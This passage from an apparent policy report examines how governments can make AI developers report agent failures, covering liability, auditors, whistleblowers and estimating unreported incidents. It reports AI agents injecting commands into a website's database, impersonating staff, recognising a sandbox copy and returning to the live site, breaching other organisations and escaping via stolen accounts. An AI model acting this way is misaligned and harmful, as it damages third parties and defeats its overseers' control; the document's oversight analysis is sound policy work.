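| Careless developer, liability regardless of care | $15 million | $40 million |
| Careful developer, negligence law | $3 million | $0 |
| Careful developer, liability regardless of care | $15 million | $40 million |

The new rule raises the careless developer's cost of staying silent without raising its cost of reporting. Victims no longer need to know that an engineer gave a warning in March, so the developer gains less by hiding the warning. Staying silent is still cheaper than reporting, but the difference falls from $31 million to $25 million.

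The rule removes a good reason for the careful developer to report. Under negligence law, that developer could publish an account of its precautions and expect to win in court. The new rule would make it pay damages despite those precautions, and a report would mainly help victims identify whom to sue. The rule would still give both developers a stronger reason to prevent failures, which is its main attraction.

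The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the evaluators found most failures and told the victims, companies would rarely benefit from staying silent, and even careless developers would have reason to report first. Without that scrutiny, Congress should pair the new liability with some relief for companies that report, such as protection from punitive damages.

### A voluntary hub or a mandatory floor

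The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, have favored starting with a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. The government could open one quickly, and officials could see what kinds of failures are reported before writing legal definitions. A bad definition wastes some time in a voluntary system, but once written into a statute it can let companies hide failures for years.

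The main weakness of a voluntary hub is that companies can ignore it, as most railroads ignored theirs. ARI wants binding rules as well. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" and asked Congress for enforceable safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

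There is some evidence that mandatory reporting changes behavior. Kesari, whom Wei and Heim cite, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The requirement may have made companies more careful with data, though breaches differ from AI failures because the stolen information often turns up elsewhere.

Supporters of mandatory reporting also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws or set a minimum. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden the reporting rules in California and New York. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the SAFE AI Act draft and a licensing bill from Sen. Adam Schiff. Companies would prefer a single set of rules, but replacing state laws with a weak federal one could reduce the number of reports the government receives.

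Industry's objections are mostly about cost and legal risk. Brown, whose law firm advises defense contractors, calls the Defense Department proposal's definitions "incredibly broad" and warns that contractors may hesitate to show the government unfinished models. That is a real danger, because the department would then learn about flaws later, when they cost more to fix. But it mainly supports narrowing the definitions and strengthening protection. Companies also disagree about regulation, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law.

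The government will need voluntary reports for a while even if Congress makes some reporting compulsory. Moran's bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models to cover, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, compulsory reports might not start until July. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect 18 months after it became law. Warner's voluntary database might not be ready any sooner, because his bill gives NIST a year to build it.

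## Checking that companies report what they find

A law can require AI companies to report failures, and legal protection can make them more willing to, but the government still has to find out whether they do. The number of reports it receives is an obvious measure, but that number can rise for good or bad reasons.

### Why the number of reports isn't enough

The number of reports depends on how many failures happen, what share of them the company detects, and what share of those it reports. Suppose a company has 40 failures in a year, detects half of them and reports half of those, so the government receives 10 reports. The next year it receives 20. Any one of three changes could explain the increase:

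| | Failures | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| More failures | 80 | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Better detection | 40 | 100% | 50% | 20 |
| Greater candor | 40 | 50% | 100% | 20 |

An official who sees only the last column can't tell whether the company has become more dangerous or more honest.

Better detection explains at least part of the surge in disclosures in 2026. Matias and Zhang note that other developers found similar incidents only after the Hugging Face breach. Detection may still be improving. In October, OpenAI said that its new monitoring software had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A replay is an easy test, because the engineers already knew what had happened. But if the software works even moderately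 well on new failures, OpenAI could report more failures even as its agents behave better.

The number of failures also depends on how many agents are in use. Matias and Zhang write that Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly passed four million users after its September release. If each agent became slightly safer while the number of agents doubled, failures would still rise. Conversely, a company that runs fewer tests has fewer failures to report. According to a congressional letter of October 29, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

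Companies could help by reporting how much they searched as well as what they found. Anthropic's first review, for example, found about one breach per 47,000 test runs. An agency could compare that rate with the next year's, but only if Anthropic searched equally well both times.

### What victims, researchers and government testers can see

To check whether a company reports what it finds, the government needs information from sources other than the company's own reports. Several groups can provide some of it, but each has gaps in what it can see.

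| Who is checking | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Damage to their own systems | Quiet intrusions, and failures that stay inside the developer |
| Security researchers | Traces that agents leave on the public internet | Private systems, and often whose agent it was |
| Government testers | Their own tests | The company's tests and internal use |
| Embedded assessors | Internal records within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope |
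| External auditors | Whatever their contract covers | Anything the contract leaves out |
| Staff | Daily work, including decisions to stay quiet | Other teams' projects |

A victim that notices an intrusion can force the developer to report it. In October 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. They tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated its staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one.

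Trajectory and Epoch published accounts on the same day, though no regulator had asked for either. Trajectory's account included an oversight gap that opened when a manager went on medical leave. Neely argues that both were candid because each was certain the other would publish. That is plausible, but Epoch is an unusually capable victim, and some of the organizations that Anthropic's models breached hadn't noticed the breach.

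Security researchers sometimes find incidents that neither the victim nor the developer has announced. In a September letter, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who had investigated the hijacking of a German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of the hijacking by June and had taken steps to cut off access. The office asked when OpenAI realized that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed these incidents. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents were misusing someone else's website.

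Researchers usually find it easier to show that a website was broken into than to show whose agent did it. Even Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker at first.

Government testers don't have that difficulty, because they choose which model to run. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents powered by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services, as Rep. Casar's office pointed out in its letter to OpenAI. The institute didn't need OpenAI's permission to discover this, but it learned only about its own tests, and most of the failures described earlier happened in the developers' tests or internal work.

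### Assessors and auditors inside the companies

Only someone with access to a developer's internal records can check for failures that harmed nobody outside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

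The comparison with banks makes oversight of Anthropic look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for the government and can demand documents, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR is involved because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

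These limits have legitimate uses. For example, a report that explained an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But the date an engineer first noticed a problem might also count as confidential, and readers would not know it was missing. Assessors could reduce this risk by stating what kind of information the company removed. A delay also gives a developer time to announce a failure that it knows an assessor is about to describe, which would make the announcement look voluntary.

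The scope of an investigation can matter more than the redactions in its report. OpenAI answered questions from Congress about the Hugging Face breach partly by citing assessments from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Rep. Casar's office noted in its follow-up that METR itself described its work in the title as a "brief independent investigation". In September Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained about the "limited scope" of the investigation into the breach and said OpenAI had failed to release the logs.

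The six companies that signed the September accord with President Trump (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, each company is also to form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls, and by January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

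The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Hugging Face breach fits that description well, so the controls should at least produce useful evidence. The commitment to board oversight is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January.

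All of these commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Their stated job is to monitor model safety rather than disclosure, so an auditor could find a company's safeguards sound without asking whether it had told anyone about the six times they failed.

Checking disclosure would be fairly simple if the contract allowed it. The auditor could pick 50 internal incident records at random and work out which the company should have reported. If 20 qualified and the company had reported 15, it would be reporting about three-quarters of the failures it knew about. To find failures the company didn't know about, the auditor would also have to search a sample of the raw logs.

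IAPS proposes that regulators approve the auditors who look for misreporting, and that the law punish companies that misreport negligently or deliberately. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors without anyone else's approval, so an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient.

### Staff who speak up and the laws that protect them

Employees can see what an auditor reading logs would miss, including what managers said when someone raised a problem. Citing *The New York Times*, the October 29 letter from Rep. Casar and 19 other House Democrats says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. According to the same account, executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The letter also says OpenAI's August reply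 to Congress didn't mention the warnings.

No federal statute protects employees specifically for reporting AI failures. Several other laws help, but each covers only certain subjects and certain listeners:

- California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
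- California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor. It is less useful for a failure that broke no law, as many control incidents probably don't.
- Federal securities rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, including through nondisclosure agreements.
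- Federal trade secret law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

Whistleblowers relied on the securities rules in July 2024 when they asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's allegedly restrictive nondisclosure agreements (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). A month earlier, after current and former staff at AI companies had called for better protection, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). A hotline is less useful to an employee who thinks senior managers know about a problem and have decided to keep quiet than to one who thinks they don't know.

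An engineer is fairly safe telling California's attorney general that a model deceived its developers in a catastrophically dangerous way. The engineer has much less protection when discussing a model's harmless escape with a safety researcher at a nonprofit, even though the nonprofit may understand the problem better.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

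OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't connect the firings to METR or the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

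OpenAI hasn't published details, but the press has reported some. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also reports that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had other reasons to worry about secrecy.

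The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In a four-page letter published on October 8, they also denied leaking concerns about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model to the press. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
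- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT department to remove it.
- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter says he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages could be a sign that someone was hiding a leak, or they could be an ordinary privacy setting. They could also worry a company that has to preserve records for lawsuits, whatever the messages said. OpenAI may also have good legal reasons not to discuss three former employees in detail.

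Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings could still discourage other staff from talking to outsiders. Employees know that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but they don't know exactly which rule the three broke. A cautious employee will avoid outside safety researchers altogether. Wang warned staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next".

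The letter also predicted that OpenAI might use the firings to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor the following month, so it didn't end that work. It is harder to judge from outside whether METR has less access than it otherwise would have had.

The House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A promise would help somewhat, but a written rule on which outsiders employees may talk to, and about what, would help more, because staff could check it before a conversation. Existing whistleblower laws probably didn't cover the researchers' conversations with METR and Greenblatt, since neither works for the government. Lawmakers could add approved outside assessors to the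 people an employee can legally tell.

### GovAI's proposals for investigating incidents

GovAI argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent parties investigate them, or that other developers learn from them. It describes the investigations after the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents as limited and voluntary. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

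Its brief makes seven recommendations, which respond to problems that the 2026 cases exposed:

| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| California didn't require a report of the Hugging Face breach | Make near-misses reportable |
| Many failures happen before a model's release | Cover training, testing and internal use |
| Companies decide how far an investigation goes | Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses |
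| Victims may not know whose agent attacked them | Require more reliable ways to trace agents |
| Investigators need logs that a company might delete | Specify what data developers must keep |
| A candid report creates legal risk | Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports |
| EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely | Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons |

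The rule on keeping data may be the most useful one for checking disclosure. An assessor, auditor or government investigator can't find an unreported failure if the developer has deleted the evidence. The rule would also be easier to enforce than a duty to report, because an inspector can check whether last month's logs exist without first deciding what counts as an incident.

Tracing agents is harder. A developer could attach an identifying signature to its agents' internet traffic, but an agent that has escaped through a stolen account may not be using the connection that adds the signature. Tracing would probably work best for ordinary misuse, such as the false police tip, in which the agent used its normal connection.

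Requiring investigations of near-misses could also discourage the reports that GovAI wants, because a company that contains an escape can avoid an investigation by telling nobody. A safe harbor could offset this.

### Estimating how many reports are missing

An agency with two separate lists of failures can estimate how many failures are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake.

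Suppose a company reports 20 failures in a year, and outsiders find 15. (These figures are invented.) Ten of the failures are on both lists. The company therefore reported 10 of the 15 failures that outsiders found, or two-thirds. If it reported two-thirds of all its failures, and that came to 20, there were about 30 in total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Ten of the 35 entries are duplicates, so the two lists together contain 25 different failures. An estimated five failures are therefore missing from both lists.

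This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a failure's presence on one list doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. With AI failures, the lists could easily be connected in several ways:

- **Some failures are easier for everyone to see.** A breach of a well-known company is likely to reach both lists, while an escape that stays on the developer's servers may reach neither. Suppose there were really 60 failures, and 30 of them never left the company. If both lists drew only on the other 30, the estimate would still be 30, and the agency would miss half of the failures.
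- **One list feeds the other.** Suppose outsiders found five of the ten shared failures only because the company had announced them. Without those five, the outsiders' list has 10 entries and the overlap is five, so the estimate rises to 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. The number missing from both lists rises from five to 15.
- **Outsiders avoid repetition.** If journalists and researchers ignore failures that the company has already disclosed, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. With an overlap of five and the original lists, it would be 60.

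The agency also has to recognize when two reports describe the same event. Anthropic's public accounts leave out the names of the organizations its models breached, so someone comparing them with a victim's report might count one breach as two, which would shrink the overlap and raise the estimate. Small numbers also make the estimate less certain. An overlap of 8 instead of 10 would raise it from 30 to about 38.

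A list from embedded assessors would help with failures that stay inside the company, because assessors can see them. It would be most useful if the assessors searched a random sample of logs instead of starting from the company's own incident files. Even then, an agency should treat the result as a rough indication. If the estimates suggest that one developer reports 80% of its failures and another reports 20%, the agency still has a good reason to inspect the second.

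### Signs that a reporting scheme is failing

An agency can look for some warning signs without estimating anything.

Companies may report only trivial failures. The EPA's Audit Policy, for example, attracted mostly paperwork violations. But a company that reports only minor failures may have no serious ones, so the agency should compare its reports with what outsiders find. If victims describe break-ins while the company reports misfiled forms, the company is probably choosing what to disclose.

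When reports arrive long after the event, the agency should measure the time from failure to detection separately from the time from detection to report. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting suggests that lawyers or executives are holding reports back. A company that wants to look prompt might record a detection date later than the real one, so the agency should occasionally check that date against the logs.

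*Companies report just before someone exposes them.* The agency can ask when a journalist, victim or assessor first contacted the company about each failure. If most reports follow such contact, as Google's announcement did, the scheme collects little that the public wouldn't have learned anyway.

*Other companies never receive the lessons.* The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the Frontier Model Forum's members were using their information-sharing agreement. An agency could ask developers each year what they had changed because of someone else's report. It could also watch for repeated failures. If one company reports that a testing contractor left an internet connection open, and six months later another company's model escapes from the same contractor's test in the same way, the agency didn't get the warning to the people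 who needed it.
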